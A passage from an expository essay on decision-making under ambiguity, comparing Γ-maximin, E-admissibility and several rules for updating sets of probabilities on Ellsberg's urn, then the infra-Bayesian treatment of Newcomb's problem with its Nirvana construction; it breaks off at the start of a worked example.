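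Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld, two of the four authors, have long criticised Γ-maximin for giving up independence. In the coin problem, Γ-maximin rejects both bets but accepts a toss between them. E-admissibility never does this, because under any one distribution a toss between two options is worth no more than the better option. If neither option is best under any distribution in the set, the toss isn't either. Schervish and colleagues add that theories without independence lead to incoherent plans in some sequences of choices.

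They also show that E-admissibility can distinguish between sets of distributions that the other rules cannot. Suppose p can be any number above 0.4, up to 0.75. The bet on heads is then better than the sure 0.4 under every distribution, but its expected value comes arbitrarily close to 0.4, so Γ-maximin ranks the two equally. Maximality correctly rules out the sure 0.4. In a more complex problem with three states, however, adding a single boundary point to the set makes another option E-admissible but changes nothing under maximality. This advantage is narrow, since it concerns sets that are missing part of their boundary, and a credal set is closed by definition.

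E-admissibility also has drawbacks, one being that an option's status can depend on which other options are available. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* treats such rules as choice functions, which select the acceptable options from a given list. If the bet on tails is removed from the list, the sure 0.4 becomes E-admissible, because it is better than the bet on heads whenever p is below 0.4. Γ-maximin scores each option independently of the others.

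The rule also often permits several options. Levi's theory has further steps for choosing among them, and one of the considerations is security. If security means the lower expectation, a follower of Levi makes both of Ellsberg's choices. Red and black are each best for some values of q, but red is more secure. The same reasoning favours black-or-yellow in the second pair. One can thus defend Ellsberg's choosers and still refuse the sure 0.4. However, without a coin to toss, Levi's chooser then bets on heads or tails and is guaranteed only 0.3.

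### Are Ellsberg's choices rational?

Ellsberg argued that Savage's conditions are too strict because many reasonable people do not wish to meet them. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) answer that these people's choices look reasonable only in isolation. In an earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), they borrow a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the chooser does not regret it after working through an analysis of the decision that adds no new information. People who judge two events together more likely than one of them alone typically fail this test, because they are embarrassed once someone explains the error. Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect Ellsberg's choosers to be just as embarrassed when they see what their preferences imply over several steps.

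One of their examples concerns money already spent. With the colours of Ellsberg's urn and a prize of 10, it runs as follows. Before the draw, the chooser may pay a cost S, which raises the payoff on yellow from 0 to 10. After the draw the chooser learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it is not, bets on red or on black. For a Γ-maximin chooser who can commit to a plan in advance, the possible plans have these lower expectations:

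| Plan | Lower expectation | With S = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay, bet on red | 10/3 | 3.33 |
| Don't pay, bet on black | 0 | 0 |
| Pay, bet on red | 10/3 − S | 0.33 |
| Pay, bet on black | 20/3 − S | **3.67** |

If the cost is 3, the best plan is to pay and bet on black. If the cost is above 10/3, the best plan is to bet on red without paying. So when the ball turns out not to be yellow, a chooser who paid bets on black, and one who didn't pay bets on red. The information and the difference between winning and losing are the same in both situations. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the sunk-cost error that economics students learn to avoid.

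But the chooser would accept the prize on yellow and bet on black even if S were 0, so the cost does not change the bet. The prize does, because a bet on black hedges it. The disagreement is over whether the prize may still influence the bet once yellow is ruled out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein hold that preferences after an observation should depend only on states that remain possible. An Ellsberg chooser who accepts this requirement will sometimes abandon the original plan or prefer not to receive information.

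Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the urn choices as misapplied caution. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may be able to manipulate them, so refusing is sensible. People carry this caution into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. On this account, Ingrid was right to decline Omega's bets, because Omega picked the question after foreseeing her answers, but she would be wrong to pay extra for the bet on red. The explanation does not address one argument for infra-Bayesianism, which is that an agent too small to model the world exactly has this limitation even when nothing in the world opposes it.

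Nehring agrees that economists have not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but does not accept that a rational chooser must therefore have a single prior. If aversion to ambiguity is rational, perhaps the difficulties over time are real and people have to get used to them. Nehring's proposal starts from incomplete preferences. One act is at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior the chooser finds reasonable. When neither act meets this condition, the chooser suspends judgement and looks for a choice that does justice to all the priors.

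Nehring illustrates this with Pascal's wager. A secular life is worth −10 if some god exists and 0 if none does. A religious life is worth 9 if the chosen god exists, −11 if a rival god exists and −1 if there is none. With only one possible god, the religious life has the higher expected utility once that god's probability exceeds 5 per cent. If there are m rival faiths with the same evidence for each, the chooser might pick one at random, which yields −11 + 20/m on average if one of the gods exists. With more than 20 faiths this is below −10, so the secular life is better than a random faith whether or not a god exists. Choosing a particular faith anyway would mean acting on the hope that it is the true one, when the chooser has equal reason to hope the same of every other faith.

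This argument works only while the rival faiths are available. If a government banned all but one, the argument would no longer count against the one that remained. Nehring keeps independence and accepts that robust choices can depend on which alternatives are available. Γ-maximin gives up independence so that its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.

Nehring proposes a rule that scores each option under every extreme prior in the set, from 0 for the lowest expected utility of any option worth considering to 1 for the highest. The rule selects the option whose lowest score is highest. Between the bets on red and black, red scores 1 if there are no black balls and 0 if there are 60, and black scores the opposite. A fair coin toss between them scores one half in both cases, so the rule selects the toss. The toss guarantees only a 1/6 chance of winning, whereas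 the bet on red guarantees 1/3. So Nehring's defence of imprecise beliefs does not extend to preferring red.

Γ-maximin has a more modest place in this theory, as what Nehring calls a "semi-rational" response to ambiguity. It follows if the chooser insists on preferences that do not depend on which alternatives are available, dislikes ambiguity and meets a few further conditions. One of these, that a decision must not depend on irrelevant details in the description of the states, rules out the compromise of treating all unknown cases as equally likely. If black and yellow get equal shares of the 2/3 probability that the ball is not red, black has a probability of 1/3. If yellow is then split into pale and dark, and all three colors get equal shares, black has only 2/9, although the bet on black is the same. The new description does not affect Γ-maximin, because the bet's lower expectation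 is 0 in both cases.

Nehring also rejects the charge that Γ-maximin is paranoid, because the chooser's belief is the whole set of priors, not the worst one. But Nehring still finds the rule less robust than it could be, because it evaluates each act only by the worst prior for that act and ignores the others.

In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) concede that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how agents should form them. Using a set of priors does not fully answer this either, because the agent still has to decide which priors to include.

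## The same urn with a hint: how to update a set of probabilities

Al-Najjar and Weinstein's sunk-cost example raised the question of whether a prize on yellow may still influence a bet once the chooser knows that the ball is not yellow. The answer depends on how the chooser should revise a set of probabilities after an observation. Bayes' rule is the answer for a single distribution, but there are several rules for revising a set, and they lead to different bets on the same urn.

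The urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black and receives 1 for a correct bet. Let p now be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The probability of yellow is 2/3 − p.

### How the plan reverses

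Before the draw, the agent can compare a plan to bet on black with a plan to bet on red. Yellow pays either way, so the first plan is equivalent to the earlier bet on black or yellow, which guarantees 2/3. The second is equivalent to the bet on red or yellow, which guarantees only 1/3. An agent using Γ-maximin therefore plans to bet on black.

Now the agent hears "not yellow". The simplest way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in it. Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos (2005), in *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees*, define conditional credal sets this way, on the assumption that every distribution gives the observation a positive probability. Statisticians call it the generalised Bayes rule. The probability of red becomes

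P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + p)

which is 1/3 if p = 2/3 and 1 if p = 0. The probability of black therefore ranges from 0 to 2/3. The lower expectations are now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent bets on red and abandons its plan.

The agent had already planned for this case, since the bet only matters if the ball isn't yellow. Someone with a single value of p would never reverse their choice, because black is a better bet than red whenever p is above 1/3, both before and after the hint.

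The imagined opponent Murphy helps explain what went wrong. Before the draw, Murphy must choose one p for the whole problem. A low p hurts a bet on black, but it also makes yellow likely, and yellow pays the agent. Conditioning every distribution lets Murphy choose p again after the draw. Yellow can no longer pay by then, so Murphy can set p = 0 and ruin the bet on black without helping the agent in any other way.

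### Paying not to be told

An agent that foresees its own reversal has a reason to avoid the hint. If it hears whether the ball is yellow, it will bet on red, which guarantees 1/3 over the whole problem, whereas without the hint it bets on black and is guaranteed 2/3. It would therefore pay up to 1/3 not to be told, or the same amount for a device that binds it to black. An expected-utility maximiser never pays to avoid free information, because it expects to use the information well or, at worst, ignore it.

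Tossing a fair coin reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. After the hint "not yellow", using the coin to choose between red and black wins with probability 1/2 for every p, so the agent prefers the toss to either bet. Before the hint, a plan to toss guarantees only a 1/2 chance of winning, and the agent would still pay up to 1/6 to avoid hearing the hint.

Kikuti and colleagues work through a related problem, adapted from Seidenfeld, in which the agent can see a coin toss before it chooses. An event E has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and the coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.5. The agent can spend 0.4 on a contract that pays 1 if the coin lands heads and E happens, or if it lands tails and E doesn't. It can instead pay 0.35 to see the coin first and then choose between a sure 0.4, a bet on E and a bet against E.

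The second purchase looks better before the coin lands. The agent could plan to bet on E after heads and against E after tails, which reproduces the contract at a lower price. The contract wins with a probability of at least 0.45, so this plan guarantees 0.10 after the fee, while the contract guarantees 0.05. But once the coin has landed, either bet may be worth only 0.25, so Γ-maximin takes the sure 0.4, which leaves 0.05 after the fee. An agent that reasons backwards from its own later choices therefore values the two purchases equally. If the coin were exactly fair, the contract would guarantee 0.10, and the agent would pay the extra 0.05 for it because it would abandon the equivalent, less expensive plan once the coin landed.

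Kikuti and colleagues acknowledge that the rule behaves strangely here. Their algorithms still work backwards through the decision tree, because listing every complete plan becomes impractical as the tree grows.

### Dilation

With a fair coin, the contract's chance of winning is exactly 1/2 before the toss. After the toss, it lies between 0.25 and 0.75, whichever way the coin landed. This is called dilation, where every possible result of an observation widens the interval for an event's probability. It seems odd that an agent can know before the toss that seeing the result will make it less certain.

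The urn is a milder case. The probability of red starts at exactly 1/3, then becomes an interval from 1/3 to 1 after "not yellow" and 0 after "yellow". This isn't dilation in the strict sense, because the probability widens after only one of the answers, but it disrupts plans in the same way.

Bradley defends sets of probabilities against the objection that dilation discredits them. One argument in their favour is that the exact 1/2 came from the coin, which balanced one unknown chance against its opposite, and not from any knowledge about E. Once the agent sees the coin, that balance is gone and its existing ignorance about E matters. This makes dilation acceptable as a description of what the agent knows, but leaves open whether the agent should act on the new interval or on its old plan.

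Other update rules avoid the widening. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) compares the generalised Bayes rule with two of them, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. In the urn, Dempster's rule amounts to keeping only the distribution that made "not yellow" most probable, p = 2/3, which gives red a probability of 1/3. The geometric rule amounts to keeping only the distribution that made "not yellow" least probable, p = 0, which makes red certain. Both rules give an exact answer, but the answers favour opposite bets. The paper proves that an observation can widen an interval under one of these two rules and narrow it under the other. It also proves that someone who starts in complete ignorance can learn nothing by using the generalised Bayes rule or the geometric rule, however strong the data. It attributes such results to assumptions that the rules add to an inexact model.

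### Commitment and rectangular sets

Dynamic consistency means that a plan judged best beforehand is still judged best after each observation. The most direct way to secure it is to choose a plan at the start and carry it out, which works perfectly in the urn example. However, the agent has to work out in advance what to do after everything it might observe. Ten yes-or-no observations have 1,024 possible sequences, so even a single choice between two actions at the end allows 2^1024 plans. An agent that merely obeys its plan also acts against its own valuation of the options at the time it acts.

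Switching to Levi's choice rule doesn't reliably prevent the reversal. Both bets are E-admissible before and after the hint, so a person who follows the rule may keep to the plan but doesn't have to. If that person breaks ties by security, the reversal returns, because black is the more secure plan before the hint and red is the more secure bet after it.

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed keeping Bayes' rule for every distribution but requiring the agent's initial set to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the observations with any members' probabilities after each observation. Murphy then gains nothing by choosing again after the observation, because any switch leads to a distribution that was already in the set. The agent can therefore compute a plan's lower expectation backwards, one observation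 at a time, and has no reason to change its plan after an observation.

The urn's set is not rectangular. Let n be the probability of "not yellow" and r the probability of red given "not yellow". Each can lie anywhere between 1/3 and 1, but the set includes only pairs with n · r = 1/3, because a third of the balls are red. A rectangular set that contains all these pairs must contain every combination of n and r in these ranges. The probability of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1, so the larger set loses the one thing the agent knew for certain about the urn. Under this set, the plan to bet on black is worth 1 − nr, which can be 0, and the plan to bet on red is worth 1 − n(1 − r), which is at least 1/3. The agent therefore bets on red both before and after the hint, which is consistent, but it gives up the plan to bet on black, which actually guarantees 2/3.

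The agent could instead make the set rectangular by shrinking it, but this would remove all Knightian uncertainty. If two distributions both give red a probability of 1/3 but differ in n, recombining them produces a distribution that gives red a different probability. The only rectangular sets that keep red at 1/3 are therefore single distributions. Rectangularity also depends on what the agent expects to observe, so a set that is rectangular for one kind of hint may not be for another.

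Rectangular sets fit problems in which the uncertainty is new at every step, but not a single urn whose unknown contents link the branches. If each draw came from a different unknown urn, the recombinations would be real possibilities, and an agent that left them out would be overconfident.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff let the update depend on the decision at hand. In *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (2007), they use an urn of 120 balls with the same structure, in which yellow pays 0 in one problem and 1 in the other. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its distributions, which it chooses so that its original plan is still best. In the 90-ball urn with yellow paying 1, the agent could keep only the distributions with p of at least 1/3. After the hint, black would win with a probability of at least 1/2, while the probability for red could be as low as 1/3. The drawback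 is that the agent has to find its best plan before it can choose beliefs to fit it.

Hill (2020) argues that the standard formalisation of dynamic consistency is mistaken and that a better one removes the conflict with theories like Γ-maximin. In Hill's view, dynamic consistency applies to the contingencies that a chooser plans for, rather than to a list drawn up by someone else. Someone who bets on the urn without expecting a hint therefore breaks no plan by reconsidering when one arrives. This is a fair defence of Ellsberg's choosers, but the agent in the present problem knows about the hint from the beginning, so it still needs a rule for updating its set of probabilities.

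### The infra-Bayesian update

The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the whole set but changes the kind of object it contains. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) explains this rule by pointing to two pieces of information an agent loses when it conditions each distribution separately.

Conditioning each distribution separately discards how well it predicted the observation. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, conditioning still treats the two equally. To keep this information, we can give each distribution μ a weight λ that shrinks when μ predicts badly.

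The other is the value of the branches that did not occur. Using weights without it would make matters worse, because the agent maximises a minimum and the lowest value therefore decides its choice. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the distribution that predicted badly can now contribute at most 0.01, so it would usually be the minimum. That low value is misleading, because most of the distribution's expected utility lay in branches where the agent would have observed something else. The update therefore adds that part back as a constant, b.

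The result is an a-measure, a pair (λμ, b). It assigns a payoff function f the value

λ · E_μ[f] + b

and the agent values f by the smallest such number over its set of a-measures. An ordinary credal set is the case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. Aryal and colleagues write the update in a form that needs three steps. Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others, and let g be the utility of a whole history.

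1. Restrict: replace λμ with λμL, which keeps the probability of histories that fit the observation and removes the rest. Don't rescale it to 1.
2. Move the excluded value: add λ · E_μ[(1 − L)g] to b. This is what μ promised in the branches that the observation has ruled out.
3. Renormalise: subtract one number from every b, then divide every member of the set by another number, so that a payoff of 0 everywhere has the value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere has the value 1.

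In the urn, each value of p starts as an ordinary distribution with λ = 1 and b = 0. Hearing "not yellow" removes the mass 2/3 − p from yellow. Since yellow would have paid 1, the same amount goes into b.

| p | Mass on red | Mass on black | b | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

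The lowest value is 2/3 for betting on black and 1/3 for betting on red, the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps its plan. Murphy can still choose an urn with no black balls (p = 0), but the a-measure for that urn includes a constant of 2/3, so betting on black is still worth 2/3. The third step changes nothing here because a sure loss after "not yellow" already has a lowest value of 0 (at p = 2/3) and a sure win has a value of 1.

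The agent only needs to update the corners of the set, which for the urn are p = 0 and p = 2/3. Aryal and colleagues point out that the first two steps are linear, so they turn straight lines into straight lines and create no new corners.

If the set contains a single distribution, there is only one constant b, and step 3 removes it, leaving Bayes' rule. The constants matter only when they differ across the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler described an equivalent update in 1993, in terms of preferences between acts and without a-measures.

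### When yellow pays nothing

Suppose instead that yellow pays 0 and everything else stays the same. Before hearing the hint, the agent is choosing between Ellsberg's first two bets, so it plans to bet on red.

After "not yellow", the masses on red and black are also the same as before, but every b is 0 because the excluded branch was worth nothing. Betting on red is worth 1/3, and betting on black is worth p, which can be as low as 0. Step 3 multiplies everything by 3, since the smallest total mass in the set is 1/3. Red is then worth 1 and black 0, so the agent bets on red, as planned.

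If the payoff on yellow is y, between 0 and 1, the constant is y(2/3 − p). Before step 3, the lowest value of a bet on red is 1/3 for every y, and the lowest value of a bet on black is 2y/3. The agent therefore switches from red to black when y rises above 1/2.

| Rule | Probability of red after "not yellow" | Bet if yellow pays 1 | Bet if yellow pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made beforehand | – | Black | Red |
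| Generalised Bayes | 1/3 to 1 | Red | Red |
| Dempster's rule | 1/3 | Black | Black |
| Geometric rule | 1 | Red | Red |
| Infra-Bayesian | Depends on what yellow pays | Black | Red |

The first three update rules don't depend on what yellow pays, so each gives the same bet in both columns and must depart from the plan in one. In this urn, the infra-Bayesian update values bets as Dempster's rule does if the excluded branch pays the most it could, and as the geometric rule does if that branch pays the least it could.

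### Dynamic consistency and its price

The general result concerns two policies that differ only in what they do after some observation. If the agent updates on that observation, using for b the value that both policies have everywhere else, it ranks their continuations in the same order as it ranked the policies at the start. The reason is an identity:

value of the policy at the start = c + k · (value of its continuation after the update)

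Here c is what the policy would be worth at the start if the payoff after the observation were always 0, and k is how much that value would rise if the payoff were always 1 instead. Neither depends on what the agent does after the observation, and k is never negative, so switching to a better continuation never makes the whole policy worse. Updating on two observations one after the other gives the same set as updating on both at once.

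The factor k plays the role of the observation's probability in the infra-Bayesian update, but it measures how much is at stake. In the urn, k is 1 if yellow pays 1 and 1/3 if yellow pays 0, although the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1 in both cases. If the agent didn't know the number of red balls either, the urn might hold only yellow balls. If yellow also paid 0, no plan could guarantee more than 0, so k would be 0 and the update would fail, as Bayes' rule does after an event of probability zero.

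An agent of this kind never needs to pay to avoid information, as long as observing something doesn't change how the environment behaves. It can choose any policy that ignores the observation, and it can rely on itself to follow the policy it chooses.

In return, its choice can depend on payoffs in branches that did not occur, as it does in the two versions of the urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this as a mistake. An agent that has heard "not yellow" knows that the urn may contain no black balls, in which case a bet on black is sure to lose. The guarantee of 2/3 no longer helps, because it applies to the whole problem as it stood before the hint and depends on yellow paying out when there are no black balls.

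Defenders of the infra-Bayesian rule can answer that Bayes' rule also ties later beliefs to earlier ones, and that someone who builds an agent judges it by how it does from the start. Guarantees for learning agents also cover performance from the start. I find no inconsistency in either position, and the urn example doesn't settle which is better, because a chooser who makes Ellsberg's choices can satisfy dynamic consistency or ignore excluded branches, but not both. The case for dynamic consistency is stronger when someone designs the agent before it observes anything, because the designer would otherwise add the missing commitments by hand. Counterfactual mugging, a later case, also depends on letting excluded branches affect the choice.

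The excluded value may also depend on the agent's own behaviour. adamShimi refers to an example by the theory's founders in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

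Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, while naming the side that came up is worth 1 and 0.25, so always saying "tails" has the better minimum. But if the coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2 in both environments, an agent that conditions on this is indifferent between the two answers, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. If "heads" earned 0.1 in the second environment, the agent would even prefer to say "heads" after conditioning, although always saying "tails" would still be the better policy beforehand.

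To stay with its policy, the agent has to add what it would have earned after tails. If it would have said "tails", this constant is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. In the original version, the totals are then 0.5 and 0.75 for saying "tails" and 1 and 0.25 for saying "heads", so "tails" is right because its worst case is better. If the agent would wrongly have said "heads" after tails, the constants are 0 and 0.25. Saying "heads" then guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0, so the agent's best answer to the same observation is "heads".

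To compute b, the agent therefore has to know what it would have done elsewhere and what that would have been worth. adamShimi notes that the update rule lets an agent decide as it goes along and still agree with the ideal plan, but doesn't solve the problem of computing the excluded value. In a large problem, computing that value may be as hard as drawing up the plan.

### Infradistributions and variational preferences

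After an update, the agent's set is usually no longer a credal set. For the urn with a payoff of 1/2 on yellow, two a-measures determine every value after step 3. One has a mass of 1/2 on red, none on black, and a constant of 1/2. The other has a mass of 1/2 on red, 1 on black, and no constant. Both bets are worth 1/2, as they should be at the switching point. But a sure payoff of 1/2 after "not yellow" is worth 3/4, whereas any set of probability distributions would give it a value of 1/2.

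Such results belong to a larger class, called infradistributions. An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of a-measures, normalised as in step 3 and subject to some technical conditions. One condition is that the set includes every a-measure that could never lower a minimum, so that two sets that give every payoff function the same value count as the same. Equivalently, an infradistribution is any way of valuing payoff functions between 0 and 1 that is continuous, gives the constant payoffs 0 and 1 the values 0 and 1, never falls when a payoff rises, and values a mixture at no less than the average value of its parts.

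Γ-maximin corresponds to the crisp infradistributions, those in which every a-measure that can determine a minimum has λ = 1 and b = 0. A crisp infradistribution represents the claim that the true distribution is in the set.

If λ is still 1 but b may vary, the rule is to maximise

min_μ (E_μ[f] + b(μ))

This is the form of variational preferences, which Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini introduced in 2006. Their chooser gives each distribution μ a penalty b(μ) instead of ruling it in or out. The penalty is 0 for the most credible distributions and higher for those the chooser takes less seriously. A distribution with a high penalty affects the choice only if the expected utility under it is low enough to offset the penalty. Γ-maximin is the case in which the penalty is 0 inside the credal set and infinite outside it.

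Choices can depend on the size of the stakes under such a rule. Suppose a chooser considers two probabilities of heads for a coin, 0.5 with no penalty and 0.3 with a penalty of 0.1. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth the smaller of 0.5 and 0.3 + 0.1, which is 0.4, so the chooser prefers a sure 0.45. If all payoffs are a fifth as large, the bet is worth the smaller of 0.1 and 0.06 + 0.1, which is 0.1, so the chooser prefers the bet to a sure 0.09. Γ-maximin would pick the sure amount both times. Variational preferences therefore don't have to satisfy the part of Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty-independence that makes choices insensitive to scale, but they still satisfy the part under which adding the same amount to every payoff leaves choices unchanged.

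General infradistributions lose that part too, since λ can also vary. In the urn with a payoff of 1/2 on yellow, the two a-measures have total masses of 1/2 and 3/2. This variation comes from combining beliefs with utilities. An updated set includes the value of what didn't happen, measured by one agent's utility function under one policy, so an agent with different aims couldn't use it as information about the urn.

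### Weighted sets of probabilities

Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung keep beliefs separate from utilities. Each distribution in their set has a weight between 0 and 1, and the highest weight is 1. After an observation, they condition every distribution by Bayes' rule, multiply its weight by the probability that the distribution had assigned to the observation, and rescale the weights so that the highest is again 1. The weight serves the same purpose as λ, but their method has no counterpart to b.

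Counting regret instead of utility avoids the trouble with low weights. An option's regret in a given state is how much less utility it yields than the best available option in that state. The chooser picks the option whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest. A low weight now makes a distribution less influential, because it shrinks the expected regret under that distribution, and each option is judged by its largest weighted expected regret.

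After "not yellow", each distribution in the urn has a weight of 1/3 + p. The expected regret of betting on black is the probability of red given the hint, so the weighted regret is 1/3 for every p. The weighted regret of betting on red is p, which can be as high as 2/3. The chooser therefore bets on black, as they would have planned to before the hint. The payoff for yellow makes no difference because it is the same under both bets and so causes no regret.

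So an agent using this rule keeps its plan in both versions of the urn without considering the excluded branch. But it doesn't make Ellsberg's choices, because it bets on black even when yellow pays nothing and red has the known odds. In other problems, it may abandon its plan if it would also have had a choice to make in the other branch, because possible regrets there count beforehand but not afterwards, which can reverse its ranking of the options. The rule's advantage is in learning. When the same unknown process produces many independent observations, the distributions that predict worse than the best one lose weight until they hardly affect the choice, and the agent can use the remaining weights for any later decision.

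## Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail: environments that depend on the policy

In some problems the payoffs, unlike the contents of Ellsberg's urn, depend on the agent's plans, because someone predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction. The best known is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Two boxes and a predictor

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A highly accurate predictor, Omega, has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would one-box.

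Causal decision theory values an act by what it brings about. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, so the probability q that it holds the million is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000q dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000q + 1,000, which is more for every q. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes a version by James Joyce that makes this argument hard to resist. On Monday a rich psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid a million dollars into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept. Refusing it now cannot put money into the account.

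Evidential decision theory values an act by the expected utility given that the agent chooses it, whether or not the act causes the result. Suppose Omega predicts correctly with probability r, whatever the agent chooses. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000r dollars and two-boxing 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000 dollars, so one-boxing is better if r is above 0.5005.

Under both theories, the agent maximises expected utility but uses different probabilities to calculate it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) write that this calculation is no longer straightforward when a theory doesn't treat agent and environment as separate.

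### What an ordinary environment leaves out

In an ordinary environment, the next observation can depend on the agent's past actions, but not on what it would do later or in other circumstances. Omega's forecast is about what the agent would do.

Newcomb's problem can still be modeled as an ordinary environment, because the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses. The environment pays $1,000,000 after one-boxing and $1,000 after two-boxing, as if Omega filled the box after the choice. These payoffs are correct, but in the actual problem Omega fills the box before the agent chooses.

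The workaround fails if the agent observes something that already depends on the forecast. Suppose a blackmailer writes only to people who would pay. Someone who would pay is then more likely to receive a letter than someone who wouldn't, before either has done anything. But an environment assigns the letter a single probability, whether or not the agent would pay. Averaging several environments doesn't help, because the average is also an environment.

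An environment can depend on an agent's policy even without a superhuman predictor. If other drivers know that a self-driving car always gives way, they may cut in front of it more often. The traffic around the car then depends on its policy as well as its latest manoeuvre.

Infra-Bayesian theory describes such problems with a law (called a belief function in early posts), which maps each policy to a set of distributions over histories. The theory's founders worked out how to build a suitable law from ordinary environments.

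### Nirvana

The construction has four steps.

1. List every deterministic policy that Omega might expect.
2. For each one, write an ordinary environment in which Omega has already made that forecast and acted on it.
3. Add a rule to every environment: if the agent ever acts against the forecast, it goes to Nirvana, an imaginary best possible outcome.
4. Let Murphy choose among these environments after seeing the agent's policy.

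Newcomb's problem needs two environments.

| Omega expects | Agent one-boxes | Agent two-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Two-boxing | Nirvana | $1,000 |

Murphy minimizes the agent's utility and so avoids Nirvana by picking whichever of the two environments has Omega correctly predicting the agent's choice. The prediction is always right even though neither environment contains any information about the agent's policy. One-boxing therefore guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

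Without Nirvana, maximin over the same set of environments makes the opposite choice and takes both boxes. One-boxing pays nothing if Omega expects two-boxing, while two-boxing pays $1,000 if Omega expects it and $1,001,000 if Omega expects one-boxing. The worst case is therefore $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Causal decision theory takes both boxes for much the same reason.

If Omega is fallible, then in the environment written for a one-boxer, Omega fills the opaque box with probability r instead of always. The agent still reaches Nirvana only by departing from the policy that environment was written for.

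An agent might neglect everything else to chase Nirvana. Infra-Bayesian decision theory rules this out by requiring that, whatever the agent's policy, Murphy can choose at least one environment in which Nirvana never happens, so the agent never counts on reaching it.

If Nirvana is infinitely good, the construction also needs deterministic policies. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one box and two would make any deterministic forecast wrong half the time, so tossing would have infinite expected value in both environments. Infra-Bayesian theorists already treat randomising devices as part of the environment, which avoids this problem.

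The construction doesn't by itself support pessimism. An agent that judged each policy by its best case would also one-box if a wrong forecast led to an infinite loss, since the forecast would always be correct in the best case. But a worst-case agent facing that infinite loss would find every policy equally bad, because Murphy would always make Omega wrong. The argument for judging policies by their worst case still has to come from the guarantee that doing so provides.

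### How good Nirvana has to be

The founders considered two values for Nirvana. The first is infinite reward. Murphy then avoids any environment with even a tiny chance of revealing a wrong forecast, which lets the construction cover a wide range of prediction problems. Infinite reward also complicates the mathematics. An update cannot add an infinite amount to the constant b of an a-measure, and mixing several hypotheses into a prior requires removing Nirvana first and restoring it afterwards.

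The second option is to give Nirvana the maximal ordinary reward, 1 at every step from then on. This keeps utilities between 0 and 1 and makes the theory easier to connect with results about learning. But Murphy may now accept a small chance of Nirvana if that makes the agent worse off elsewhere. For example, suppose an agent can take a sure 0.3 or deal with a predictor who gives 0.5 to anyone it expects to keep a promise, and nothing to anyone else. The promise matters only in a situation that arises one time in a thousand. An agent that would keep it should receive about 0.5. But Murphy can make the predictor expect a broken promise. The agent then gets nothing in 999 cases out of a thousand and at most 1 in the remaining case, so dealing with the predictor guarantees no more than 0.001, and the agent takes the sure 0.3. If Nirvana's reward were infinite, Murphy would avoid the wrong forecast,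 because even a small chance of Nirvana would make the agent's expected utility infinite.

A later version removes the Nirvana outcome and uses losses between 0 and 1. When the agent acts against the forecast, the history stops and its probability disappears. The result is a contribution θ, which assigns histories weights that add up to at most 1. The missing weight represents the probability of a logical contradiction.

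A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the zero contribution and, for every contribution in it, all smaller ones. It resembles a set of distributions with degrees of membership, in which a distribution μ belongs to degree p if p is the largest number for which pμ is in the set. The expected loss of a policy is the largest value of

Σ_h θ(h) · L(h)

over the set, where L(h) is the loss of history h. The smaller contributions never raise this maximum.

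Missing mass adds nothing to the loss, and 0 is the lowest possible loss. For a single round, then, a contradiction is worth as much as the maximal reward. The same calculation in utilities, with u = 1 − L, gives each contribution the value

Σ_h θ(h) · u(h) + (1 − Σ_h θ(h))

so the missing mass acts as the constant in an a-measure. Over several rounds, missing mass is more generous than a reward that starts when the forecast fails, because the losses of earlier rounds disappear along with the history.

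For Newcomb's problem, let the loss be 0 for receiving $1,000,000 and 1 for receiving $1,000.

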